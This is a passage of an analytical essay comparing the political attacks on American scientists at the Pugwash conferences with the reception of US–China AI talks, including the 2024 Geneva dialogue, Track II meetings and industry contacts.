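Together, these conclusions amount to calling the Americans useful idiots, but they include no allegation that an American took orders from Moscow or gave away a secret. According to the federation, the staff also conceded that its complaint about pressure on delegates to be unanimous might not apply to the most recent conference.

Some of the evidence was sound. The French communist was the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who did help found the conferences, and nobody disputed where Eaton's money went. The evidence about the effect on Americans was much weaker. Paul Rubinson, who wrote the chapter on the United States in Kraft and Sachse, treats Senator Thomas Dodd as the report's author and says that Dodd relied on favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing papers such as *The Daily Worker*. Such praise shows that communists liked the conferences,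 but it is little evidence that the Americans there had changed their minds about anything.

### What the attacks cost, and how the Americans adapted

At first the staff analysis did little damage. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had attended the conferences in spring 1958 and late 1960, became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. He still held the post in 1963, when the Senate took up the test ban and conservative senators revived Dodd's attacks.

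Pauling suffered more, though it is unclear how much of this was because of the petition. The Academy of Achievement, which publishes profiles of prominent people, says he lost friends, research funding and his job at the California Institute of Technology because of his activism. It also says the State Department had taken away his passport and relented when he won his first Nobel Prize in 1954, so his troubles began before both the petition and Pugwash. According to Oregon State University, which keeps his papers, he sued for an injunction against Dodd and the subcommittee's chairman, James Eastland. The subcommittee questioned him again on 11 October 1960 but never had him prosecuted for contempt.

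The penalty for the American group as a whole came later, when it lost access. Kennedy had sent greetings to the conferences, but when two participants asked for a similar message from Lyndon Johnson in September 1964, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, declined. A State Department official had warned Bundy that a message might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". Rubinson finds little sign that Johnson would have been attacked, since nobody had mentioned Pugwash in the Congressional Record for two years. But the worry had some basis, because the subcommittee's staff produced a second report that autumn, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). Johnson also kept his distance because he disliked scientists advising him on foreign policy and because many of them opposed his war in Vietnam.

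The American group was also short of money. It wanted $50,000 for 1963 and in most years operated on about half that. Harrison Brown, one of its leaders, described the larger foundations as "jittery". But Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who raised most of the funds, said in 1965 that money was short because old supporters were now giving to civil rights. The Ford Foundation began to contribute substantially in the same period.

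The organisers had begun to distance themselves from Eaton before the Senate staff published anything. According to a statement FAS printed in 1960, they raised most of the money for the 1958 conference in Austria from other donors, asked Eaton only for secretarial help in 1959, and turned down even that for the 1960 Moscow conference. But the American group's accounts for 1962 still include $1,200 from Eaton, and in 1967 a fundraiser who had wondered whether Eaton was among the "untouchables" asked him for $10,000.

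Senior American and British members also chose delegates with critics in mind. They tried to bring Western scientists from both left and right, including some with government connections, who made the group look neutral and could take its ideas to officials. Eric Burhop, a physicist in Britain who had helped organise the first conference, stepped back because he feared that his left-wing reputation would harm it. He is one of the few named people whose reason for withdrawing is known, although he seems to have been protecting the conferences more than himself.

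Dealings with Washington were more strained. The State Department sent no official representative, so that it could disown a bad meeting. It did discreetly brief American participants beforehand, and Feld sent it the conference papers afterwards. In 1964 a press release from the conference at Karlovy Vary, in Czechoslovakia, reported that a working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior Soviet specialist, called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld thought this unfair, but he believed Washington was treating the next meeting, in Venice, as a test, so he took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" there than he normally would have. Thompson still complained. The Americans would not go as far as silencing their Soviet colleagues, and Rubinson concludes that they gave up influence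 to keep their independence.

They worried more about the opposite accusation, that they were too close to Washington. In 1967 *The New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly funded a wide range of private organisations, and Feld assured Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general in London, that he was keeping the list of American participants "clean". A colleague recalled that the group had once turned down a candidate who was reportedly living entirely on CIA money. Americans at Pugwash needed enough distance from Washington to be credible to Europeans, but not so much that they lost Washington's trust.

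It is unclear whether the attacks kept other scientists away. In a survey of British scientists, Rotblat found 48 per cent in favour of Pugwash, 27 per cent against and 25 per cent indifferent. When he asked why so many had ignored an earlier questionnaire, 17.5 per cent said they did not want to be involved in anything political. Some of them may have been afraid, but others probably thought scientists should stay out of politics.

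### What the Soviet delegates were told to do

The Senate staff were largely right about the Soviet side, and they understated the case. In another chapter of Kraft and Sachse, Fabian Lüscher uses the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee to show that the party's leadership approved the four-man delegation to the first conference. The delegation's head, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a chemist, party member and senior official of the Academy. Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially Topchiev's translator and aide, was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

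Soviet delegates travelled with written instructions, which ran to twelve pages for the second conference, in 1958. They were to mobilise their fellow scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, and to cite the launch of the Sputnik satellite as proof of its urgency. They were also to say that nuclear weapons created radiation hazards but the peaceful use of atomic energy never did. For a later meeting that year, they were told to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East. In 1959 they were to attack Western objections to a test ban that lacked adequate inspection. Soviet leaders also used the conferences at home. After the first one, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested exploiting the scientists' movement, and within weeks the party had arranged newspaper articles, a statement with 198 signatures and a congress of more than 2,000 people.

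Yet the same delegates also took American ideas back to the Soviet leadership. In 1958 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, proposed private talks on disarmament between small groups of Soviet and American scientists. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme put the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, and the leadership approved it that June. The talks took place after the Moscow conference of 1960 and became a regular study group. In 1959 Topchiev sent the party's Central Committee a paper by Szilard that he considered appalling, a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. He advised against printing it in the Soviet press because the editors would have to attack it, which would spoil relations with Szilard.

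Lüscher builds on Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which challenged the view that Soviet delegates only promoted the party line. Lüscher describes them as loyal both to the party and to their fellow scientists. He cautions that the delegates' reports probably exaggerate their obedience, since those who wanted to travel again had to report that they had defended the party line, and that little evidence survives of what they said over dinner.

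Party control also made these men useful to talk to, since a scientist the party did not trust could not have put a proposal in front of Khrushchev. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist who attended, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet delegates always represented their government's position, and he thought contact with them valuable because they were so close to power. He published this in 1991, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But Alvin Weinberg, another American physicist, was already complaining in 1965 that the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully" insisted on their own wording at one conference. Americans who saw this and kept coming knew whom they were dealing with, though they may have misjudged the drawbacks. Feld called the occasional Soviet propaganda advantage "a small price to pay".

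Some of them were naive in another way. Eugene Rabinowitch, who organised the American side of the early conferences, believed that scientific training gave people a detachment that helped them avoid the errors of partisan politicians. This was much too hopeful, because the Soviet speakers had instructions from their government.

### The test ban and the treaty on missile defences

The best-documented contribution to the 1963 treaty came through Wiesner. After the Moscow conference he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In 1987 he wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". He was judging his own work, but he was in the White House while Kennedy was deciding.

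The nuclear powers had stopped testing in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. This gave Wiesner's critics a serious argument. During the Senate hearings on the test ban treaty, senators said that Soviet scientists had lied to him in Moscow while planning tests all along. The scientists may have misled him, or they may not have known about the plans.

The treaty, signed in August 1963, is hard to reconcile with the fear that Pugwash would persuade Americans to give up inspections. Moscow had wanted to ban all tests without admitting inspectors Washington would trust. The two governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Pugwash was at most one cause among several, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably did more to make both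 leaders want an agreement.

The Americans did the persuading on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They argued that a shield against missiles would prompt the other side to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann put this to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, and scientists went on discussing it at Pugwash and in the study group that Szilard had proposed. When Johnson's defence secretary made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it, but by 1972 Moscow had accepted strict limits. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an expensive race against American technology, so historians cannot say how much the scientists' arguments contributed. Even so, the episode counts against the claim that influence at Pugwash ran only from East to West.

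Participants disagreed about the results. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who attended for years, wrote in 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", though he granted that they had educated people, some of them very important.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Soviet and American physicists had almost nothing to sell each other, since trade between their countries was slight, and a test ban threatened no company's main product. AI is a commercial business in both the United States and China. A delegate may work for an AI developer or own shares in one, and a safety rule may hurt one firm and help its rival, so critics of today's talks can question delegates' financial motives as well as their loyalty. China also wants access to advanced chips, which the United States controls, and there was no real equivalent at Pugwash.

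Governments also owned every nuclear weapon. Wiesner convinced Kennedy, who could order American tests to stop. But private companies build the most advanced American AI, so a president who reached an agreement with Beijing would still have to get them to comply through law, contracts or persuasion. An expert who briefs only the White House today therefore reaches a smaller share of the decision-makers than Wiesner did.

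AI is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, and this difference favours the critics most. If a physicist let slip a detail of a bomb design, the listener still needed uranium or plutonium and the factories to produce it. A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Nobody hands over such files at an expert meeting, but a useful training method can be short enough to explain in conversation. A rival that already has chips and engineers could apply it within weeks.

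## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The American officials who went to Geneva in May 2024 represented a government that could relax its export controls, so their meeting is a good test of the charge of appeasement. The meeting lasted seven hours and ended without a joint statement, and the two governments held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

### From the Woodside summit to Geneva

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed that government experts needed to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that he thought Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely wanted some form of cooperation, but that "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough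 force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

The meeting took six months to arrange. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed to it in Beijing in April 2024, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, Reuters). Unofficial talks between experts at Brookings and Tsinghua may have helped. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit them with laying some of the groundwork, though both men also write for Brookings.

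Congress was already watching contacts with Beijing. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Young Kim, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on the Indo-Pacific, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in 2023 after reports that Raimondo might join a working group with the Chinese government. Officials planning new talks on AI had reason to expect similar letters.

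### What officials said before the meeting

On 13 May, the day before the talks, senior officials briefed reporters by telephone on condition of anonymity, as Keaten (2024) noted in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*. They spent much of the call explaining the limits of the talks. One official told Reuters that the talks were "not focused on promoting any form of technical collaboration" and that American technology protection policies, which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation". The same official complained that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

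Officials also promised very little. The Washington Times (2024) quoted one as saying that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables". According to *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024), reporters learned in advance that there would be no joint statement. A second official made the only positive case, telling Reuters that "communication on critical AI risks can make the world safer".

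These remarks answered in advance most of what a hawk might have said. The administration had publicly ruled out trading chips for promises and had told people not to expect a breakthrough, so critics could hardly accuse it of naivety on either point. But officials had other reasons to talk this way. Telling reporters that export controls were off the table also discouraged Beijing from raising them, and low expectations keep any first meeting from looking like a failure. Anonymous briefings are routine in Washington, and the White House named its two delegation heads in advance, so it was not hiding who would lead its side.

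### Who came, and what they said

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the talks for China. According to the Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated in full, he brought officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

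Each side had roughly nine people, and both stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024). Capelouto, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, had listed AI in nuclear arsenals among the subjects that officials said were probably off the agenda, so the mention of nuclear war is slightly surprising.

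The governments described the day separately.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| AI risk | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy for people to realise its benefits | AI brings opportunities and risks, and should be beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | Countries should build a consensus on safe AI | The United Nations should lead |
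| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The American complaint was one sentence long. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, noted that the White House spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, did not elaborate on the type of misuse, and that China uses AI in one of the world's most intrusive surveillance systems. By publishing the complaint, the administration could answer anyone who said its officials had sat politely through a lecture. But officials had said beforehand that they would raise such concerns in Geneva, so they did not invent the complaint afterwards to look tough.

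### Few named attacks at the time

Named attacks on the talks from May 2024 are very hard to find. *The Washington Times*, a conservative daily, quoted officials at length but no critics. Fox News ran an Associated Press report, *First AI talks begin between Chinese and US envoys* (2024). In their account of the outcome, Keaten and Chan cited fears among members of Congress about Chinese deepfakes but quoted none of them attacking the meeting. No senator's statement, think tank paper or newspaper column calling Chhabra or Center naive has come to light. A remark at a hearing or on social media could easily have gone unnoticed, but there was nothing like the Senate staff's campaign against Pugwash.

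Most experts who commented at the time were mildly approving. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works largely on defence, said it was "vitally important" for the two countries to begin frank discussions, according to Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, wrote in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that the two sides had set the bar low but considered the meeting a useful precedent. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*.

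In August 2024, Karman Lucero criticized both governments in Project Syndicate, writing that the talks showed the two countries would "continue to pay lip service to dialogue" despite their rivalry. This is almost the opposite of calling the Americans naive, since people who only pretend to negotiate aren't being fooled.

The careful briefings may have kept critics quiet, but the talks also gave them very little to attack. Mid-level officials met behind closed doors and signed nothing, and the export controls that China hawks cared about stayed in force. Some potential critics may also never have heard of the meeting.

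There is no sign that anyone suffered for taking part in the talks either. Center, who moved to Johns Hopkins University after leaving government, was still giving interviews about them in September 2026. He had been a political-level envoy in an administration that lost the White House, which is enough to explain his departure from the State Department.

### Whether Washington conceded anything

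Chinese delegates asked Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology transfer and proposed joint AI research and development projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). American officials had ruled out both before they left home. They also gave no public support to the Chinese view that the United Nations should lead on AI rules. The article describes that position as partly a way to keep Washington and American companies from having the decisive say.

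In the week of the meeting, Reuters reported that the administration was planning to tighten its technology restrictions on China by limiting access to the software behind the most advanced American AI models, in addition to the existing limits on chips. Nobody has identified a restriction that the administration dropped or delayed for the sake of the talks.

A critic could still point to less visible concessions, such as prestige. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) on the day of the talks that Beijing wanted to show itself as a responsible power with a leading role in global governance. Meeting with the White House helped it do that. But China and the United States had both already signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a British summit in November 2023, so the Geneva talks added little to China's standing.

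Zhao also said that China saw international discussions as a source of insight and influence. The Americans did explain how they managed AI risk, but officials had said they would describe voluntary commitments from leading companies and required safety tests, both of which were already public. Washington could learn from the talks too. Former officials argued for renewing them in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, because such meetings offer valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

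The best remaining objection is perhaps to the agenda. According to Capelouto's summary, the White House signalled that specific complaints about Chinese hacking were unlikely to come up. American officials were then accusing Chinese hackers of planting malicious software in American power, water and transport systems, and a hawk could fairly ask why anyone would discuss AI safety with Beijing without raising that. But leaving a subject out of one day of talks is not the same as giving up a position on it, and American officials kept making the accusation elsewhere. On the public evidence, Washington conceded nothing that would support the charge of appeasement.

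### Technical experts and diplomats

The usual explanation for the poor result is that the two governments sent mismatched delegations. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch for the same reason and says it drifted into politics and trade. The four participants who spoke to the *Los Angeles Times* said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

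The lists of delegates only partly fit this explanation. Three of the Chinese bodies, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, work on technology, while Chhabra and Center held policy jobs. The mismatch may still have been real, because neither government published the full list of names and the Chinese bodies could have sent diplomats rather than engineers. The clearest evidence for it is the choice of Yang as co-chair, since his department handles relations with the United States and has no special responsibility for AI.

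The Americans had some warning that China might not focus on technical risk. On the eve of the meeting, Reuters named only two Chinese bodies that would attend, the foreign ministry and the state planning commission, and neither was an obvious choice for an exchange on testing advanced models. Beijing had also been complaining publicly about chip controls for some time. If the Americans expected to spend the day on technical risk, they misjudged what China was coming for, and that misjudgment is the best evidence of naivety in the episode.

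How badly the Americans misjudged the talks depends on why the Chinese delegates behaved as they did, and the American officials who have spoken about it disagree. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), an NPR radio interview, Center says the Chinese were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan thinks they meant what they said. In his view, Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at most tasks, so talk of losing control of it struck them as abstract. He adds that they tend to regard any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was also in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was ever as uninterested in such powerful AI, or as ignorant of its dangers, as it claimed.

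If Sullivan is right, the Americans overestimated how much the two sides had in common, a mistake that better preparation could have corrected. Center's and Remler's accounts are closer to the hawks' view that Beijing used a safety meeting for other purposes. However, everyone who has described the day in detail is American, and all but a few of them spoke two years later. The official Chinese account does acknowledge that AI poses risks. Chinese delegates may also have seen the export controls as part of the subject, since an American decision about chips affects China's AI more than anything else discussed.

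Accounts also differ on what the Americans expected. The *Los Angeles Times* says that they arrived with high hopes that were "abruptly dashed", but their colleagues had told reporters the day before to expect almost nothing. Officials may have hoped for more than they admitted publicly, or later accounts may have exaggerated their disappointment. Either way, their hopes did not lead them to offer anything.

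The participants have become more guarded in hindsight, but they have not concluded that the talks were a mistake. In September 2026 Center advised American negotiators to manage expectations, to have a way to test and verify whatever China agreed to, and to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI". Remler asked for "clear-eyed expectations". Both sound more like hawks than like people hawks would call naive. But Center still thought the two governments could cooperate on narrow national security risks, and he saw more researchers in China taking the dangers seriously than in 2024. He seems to have changed his approach because of what happened at the talks, since he had faced hardly any public criticism.

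### Why no second round followed

Biden had eight months left in office after Geneva. On 6 June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington wanted to continue the dialogue, and he suggested comparing how each country aligned its most advanced models with human values. The dialogue did not continue, and neither government has fully explained why in public. One likely reason is that Beijing felt less urgency. Another is the dispute over chips, because China could not get what it had come for and the Americans had already said they would not discuss it.

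Sullivan says that after the American election he told Donald Trump's incoming team that they "should really pick up that dialogue", but that they took a more hands-off view of AI and did not seem interested. His account needs some caution because he is describing his political opponents, but it fits Harjani's warning, a week after Geneva, that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. The governments did not agree to resume the talks until May 2026.

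No public document shows that officials held back for fear of criticism in an election year, as Lyndon Johnson's White House did in 1964. Fick called for more talks at an event in Washington three weeks after the first round had produced nothing, which suggests that at least one senior official was not worried about being seen to want them.

### The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a 2025 study from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, called the results of the official talks modest and the nuclear statement their most significant advance.

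Geneva was probably a useful step towards the statement, but the presidents might well have agreed on it without the talks. The delegations had discussed the danger there, and Harjani had proposed human control of nuclear weapons as the obvious next subject. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal", a sign that the two countries could do something together on AI. But the United States had already made its own pledge in 2022. According to *The Washington Times*, there were rumours before the Woodside summit that Biden would announce a deal covering AI in nuclear weapons. Early in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American position. Brookings gives some of the credit to the unofficial dialogues.

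It is also a poor example of appeasement. Washington had already promised to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by repeating the promise, while Beijing publicly accepted a position it had previously declined to endorse. Brookings points out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

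Hawks' reactions to the statement are less clear than those of its supporters. The obvious objections had been made before the presidents met. Scharre, who supported the Geneva talks, had said in May that human control of nuclear weapons seemed "a low bar to clear". China-US Focus had warned in June that parallel declarations by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce. Both objections make the statement less valuable, but neither shows that Biden was fooled, because the United States did not withdraw a weapon or relax a control in return.

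The statement is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the presidents referred only to the decision to use them. Either country could still use AI to analyze its radar and satellite data and warn a human commander that an attack was under way.

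## Unofficial expert dialogues and what taking part costs

American and Chinese experts kept meeting during the two years when their governments held no AI talks. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, each a series that may have included many meetings. Only two dealt mainly with the risks of the most advanced models. The group put the number of US–China dialogues on all subjects at more than 40, so only a small share were about AI.

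Concordia's count has since risen to 12, according to Kimmel. The increase is hard to interpret because the two counts may not cover the same years, and both include dialogues with Western countries other than the United States.

### Brookings and Tsinghua on military AI

The dialogue that Brookings and CISS began in 2019 covers AI in national security, especially in weapons. Its American members include Kahl, Edelman and Hass. CISS says that Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke at the Munich round in February 2025. Brookings says the teams meet in neutral countries, but CISS says the first round was in Beijing. Members talk in private and publish some of the results later.

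By spring 2024 the teams had agreed on several principles, which Brookings set out shortly before the official talks in Geneva. Weapons that use AI should comply with the laws of war, which require armies to tell combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Humans should oversee such weapons, and should make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon and be accountable for it. Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle on nuclear weapons that November. The dialogue did not produce the American position, which was older, but it may have given Washington early evidence that well-connected Chinese experts could accept it.

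The teams have also produced a glossary. At the ninth round, in February 2024, they discussed its first six entries, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published, and did not try to write common ones. The glossary is hard to attack because comparing published definitions gives away no secrets. It came out in August 2024 and the teams updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, which calls it a modest contribution.

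Participants differ on how well the dialogue has gone. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) claims "significant consensus and progress" after nine rounds. But in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao Qian of CISS and her colleague Zhu Rongsheng write that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly" as strategic differences grew. Hass said on the Brookings podcast that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and that progress then came in jumps. MacCarthy and Schonander count the dialogue's most recent product as progress, a 2026 report on the risk that terrorists and other non-state groups will misuse AI.

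### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, bring together computer scientists who worry about the most advanced AI systems. The dialogues' founders include Stuart Russell, who is British but works in the United States. Participants have met five times since October 2023, twice in China and three times in Europe.

The talks are closed, but the participants sign public statements. The statements from the first two meetings warned that terrorists might use AI to build weapons of mass destruction and that people might lose control of AI, which could lead to human extinction. The second, from Beijing in March 2024, also proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. According to Concordia, senior policy experts and several people from Chinese industry attended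 the Beijing meeting.

A signed statement exposes a participant more than the Brookings format does, because a critic can quote it and ask why an American signed alongside scholars from a one-party state. But the critic can also read what the American agreed to, and the red lines would restrict Chinese laboratories as much as American ones.

In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says such statements may also reassure people who fear that one country is tricking the other into slowing down. They can offer only limited reassurance, because a scientist's signature shows what he is willing to say in public but does not commit his government or employer to anything.

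### The company meetings in Geneva

In July and October 2023, months before the official talks in the same city, staff from American AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva. The meetings became public on 11 January 2024, when the *Financial Times* reported them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere took part, along with representatives of Tsinghua University, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, brokered the meetings. DailyAI, relaying the *Financial Times*, says the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent and Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks.

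Participants discussed the risks of AI and ways to regulate it, but they published very little, and nothing like the scientists' declarations or the Brookings glossary. That left the press with a story about secrecy. In *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, published in the conservative Virginia Star, Cohen (2024) wrote that the companies had been "secretly discussing" regulation and described Tsinghua as "CCP-backed" (backed by the Chinese Communist Party). Cohen's opening paragraphs do not say that anyone was duped or took orders, although a reader could easily suspect it.

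Outlets that didn't object to the meetings also led with their secrecy. Asia Business Daily interpreted the talks as a move towards shared safety measures, but headlined its article *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. According to *Il Sole 24 Ore*, governments knew about the meetings, so the talks were secret only from the public.

### What participants say it has cost them

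Anyone can read the hostile coverage of the Geneva meetings, but the evidence for other downsides of taking part comes mostly from interviews with a few participants.

The fullest account comes from a fourth dialogue, which met in Thailand in May 2024. Its American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. According to Founders Pledge, which helped pay for the series, the organisers were the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and a group called INHR. Before they left, Shanahan and a former senior official who asked not to be named both acknowledged to DefenseScoop that people had criticised them for taking part. Shanahan said he understood the pessimists and could be cynical himself, but he walked into every meeting "with my eyes wide open". He also said he had plenty of other work and was not doing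 this to feel good.

In DefenseScoop's report, neither man mentions losing a job, contract or invitation, so their experiences count here as criticism rather than a penalty.

The unnamed official also assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. This didn't worry the official, because the Americans wanted to get information across and a Chinese intelligence report would deliver it faster. The anecdote isn't evidence of a particular case of spying. It does count against the charge of naivety, since the official expected surveillance and had thought about how to use it.

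The meetings could be unpleasant too. The official recalled that during a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a 75 per cent safety level. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked what would be lost: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The Americans kept attending, and by 2024 they were trying to finish a set of standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

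Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track II inside government and since leaving it. He and Edelman treat this as doubt about whether outsiders can achieve anything, and neither says his loyalty was attacked. Geopolitechs describes its author enjoying taking part in similar exchanges, even when the arguments became intense.

None of these accounts mentions questions from a border officer, pressure from a funder or trouble over a security clearance, but that is only weak evidence that such things don't happen. Americans who hold clearances must report foreign travel and certain continuing ties with foreigners, so a dialogue with Chinese experts at least means paperwork for them. Some of them probably also worry about how an investigator will interpret their participation, and they would have good reason not to tell a reporter. Kimmel's poll of 13 experts might have been a chance to ask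 in confidence, but he asked about the prospects for official talks, not whether dialogue had caused problems for the people involved.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, suggest that AI developers might be wary of sending staff who could reveal what the company has achieved internally. This is their inference, and they cite no company that refused staff permission to attend. Three developers did send people to Geneva in 2023.

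Participants also face a remote legal risk under the Logan Act of 1799, which makes it a crime for private citizens to conduct certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments. Prosecutors have brought charges under it only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and never won a conviction. Founders Pledge nevertheless advises organisers to make very clear that they are unofficial and to keep their own government informed. The law probably matters more because critics can cite it than because delegates might be prosecuted.

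### Precautions and their price

Brookings says its teams worked discreetly, partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Organisers and participants told Founders Pledge that Chinese delegates often read out prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more freely in side conversations, sometimes over a drink. As a result, the most useful remarks often can't be published.

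This makes it hard for participants to defend themselves. An American can't prove that a Chinese expert was candid at the bar without betraying him, and outsiders must take the organisers' word for much of what a dialogue achieved. Some members of the Brookings dialogue saw a related problem years ago. According to CISS, experts at the fifth round said the teams needed to turn their research into public information. By 2026 the teams had made some progress on this, and that summer Edelman shared a stage with Xiao Qian at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

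Publishing names, funders and agreed texts would answer some of the suspicion without exposing private remarks. Gaps can easily appear in the public record of funding. Founders Pledge says it made or advised on a $100,000 grant to a Brookings dialogue on AI with China, but Brookings named two other philanthropies as the funders of its dialogue. The grant may have come at a different time, but a hostile reader who compared the two pages could still present the discrepancy as concealment.

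**Third countries.** The groups have met in Germany, Switzerland, Thailand, Italy and Britain. At a neutral venue, neither side appears to be visiting the other, and Americans probably face less surveillance than they would in China. But such trips are expensive and can look secretive or luxurious. Founders Pledge recommends paying for good hotels, business-class flights and, where the culture allows, subsidised alcohol, because comfort attracts senior people and helps them talk. The argument is sensible enough, but a hostile newspaper could use the recommendation to embarrass participants.

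Retired officials know how government works and can pass on what they heard to old colleagues "over a beer", as the unnamed delegate put it. They also have less to lose than someone still in office. Their government sometimes gives them questions to ask. In early November 2023, half a dozen retired American officers met retired Chinese counterparts in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2024). Pentagon and White House officials preparing for Biden's meeting with Xi had asked them to sound out the Chinese side.

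One of those officers was Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications. A hawk who worries about leaks would be more alarmed by his participation than by a professor's, since he knows far more secrets, though he also has decades of training in keeping them.

Retired officials are also associated with a party if a president appointed them. Founders Pledge compares Track II to a shadow cabinet, the team of spokesmen an opposition party keeps ready for government, and suggests that officials who lose their jobs after an election could join a dialogue to preserve its progress. The idea is practical, but the new administration may see the dialogue as its predecessor's foreign policy continued from outside government.

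Guest and Williams looked for subjects that experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information. They recommend comparing how developers assess risks before releasing a model, how regulators have fared in each country and which uses of AI should be off limits. They would limit discussion of technical safety methods to those that do little to make a model more capable.

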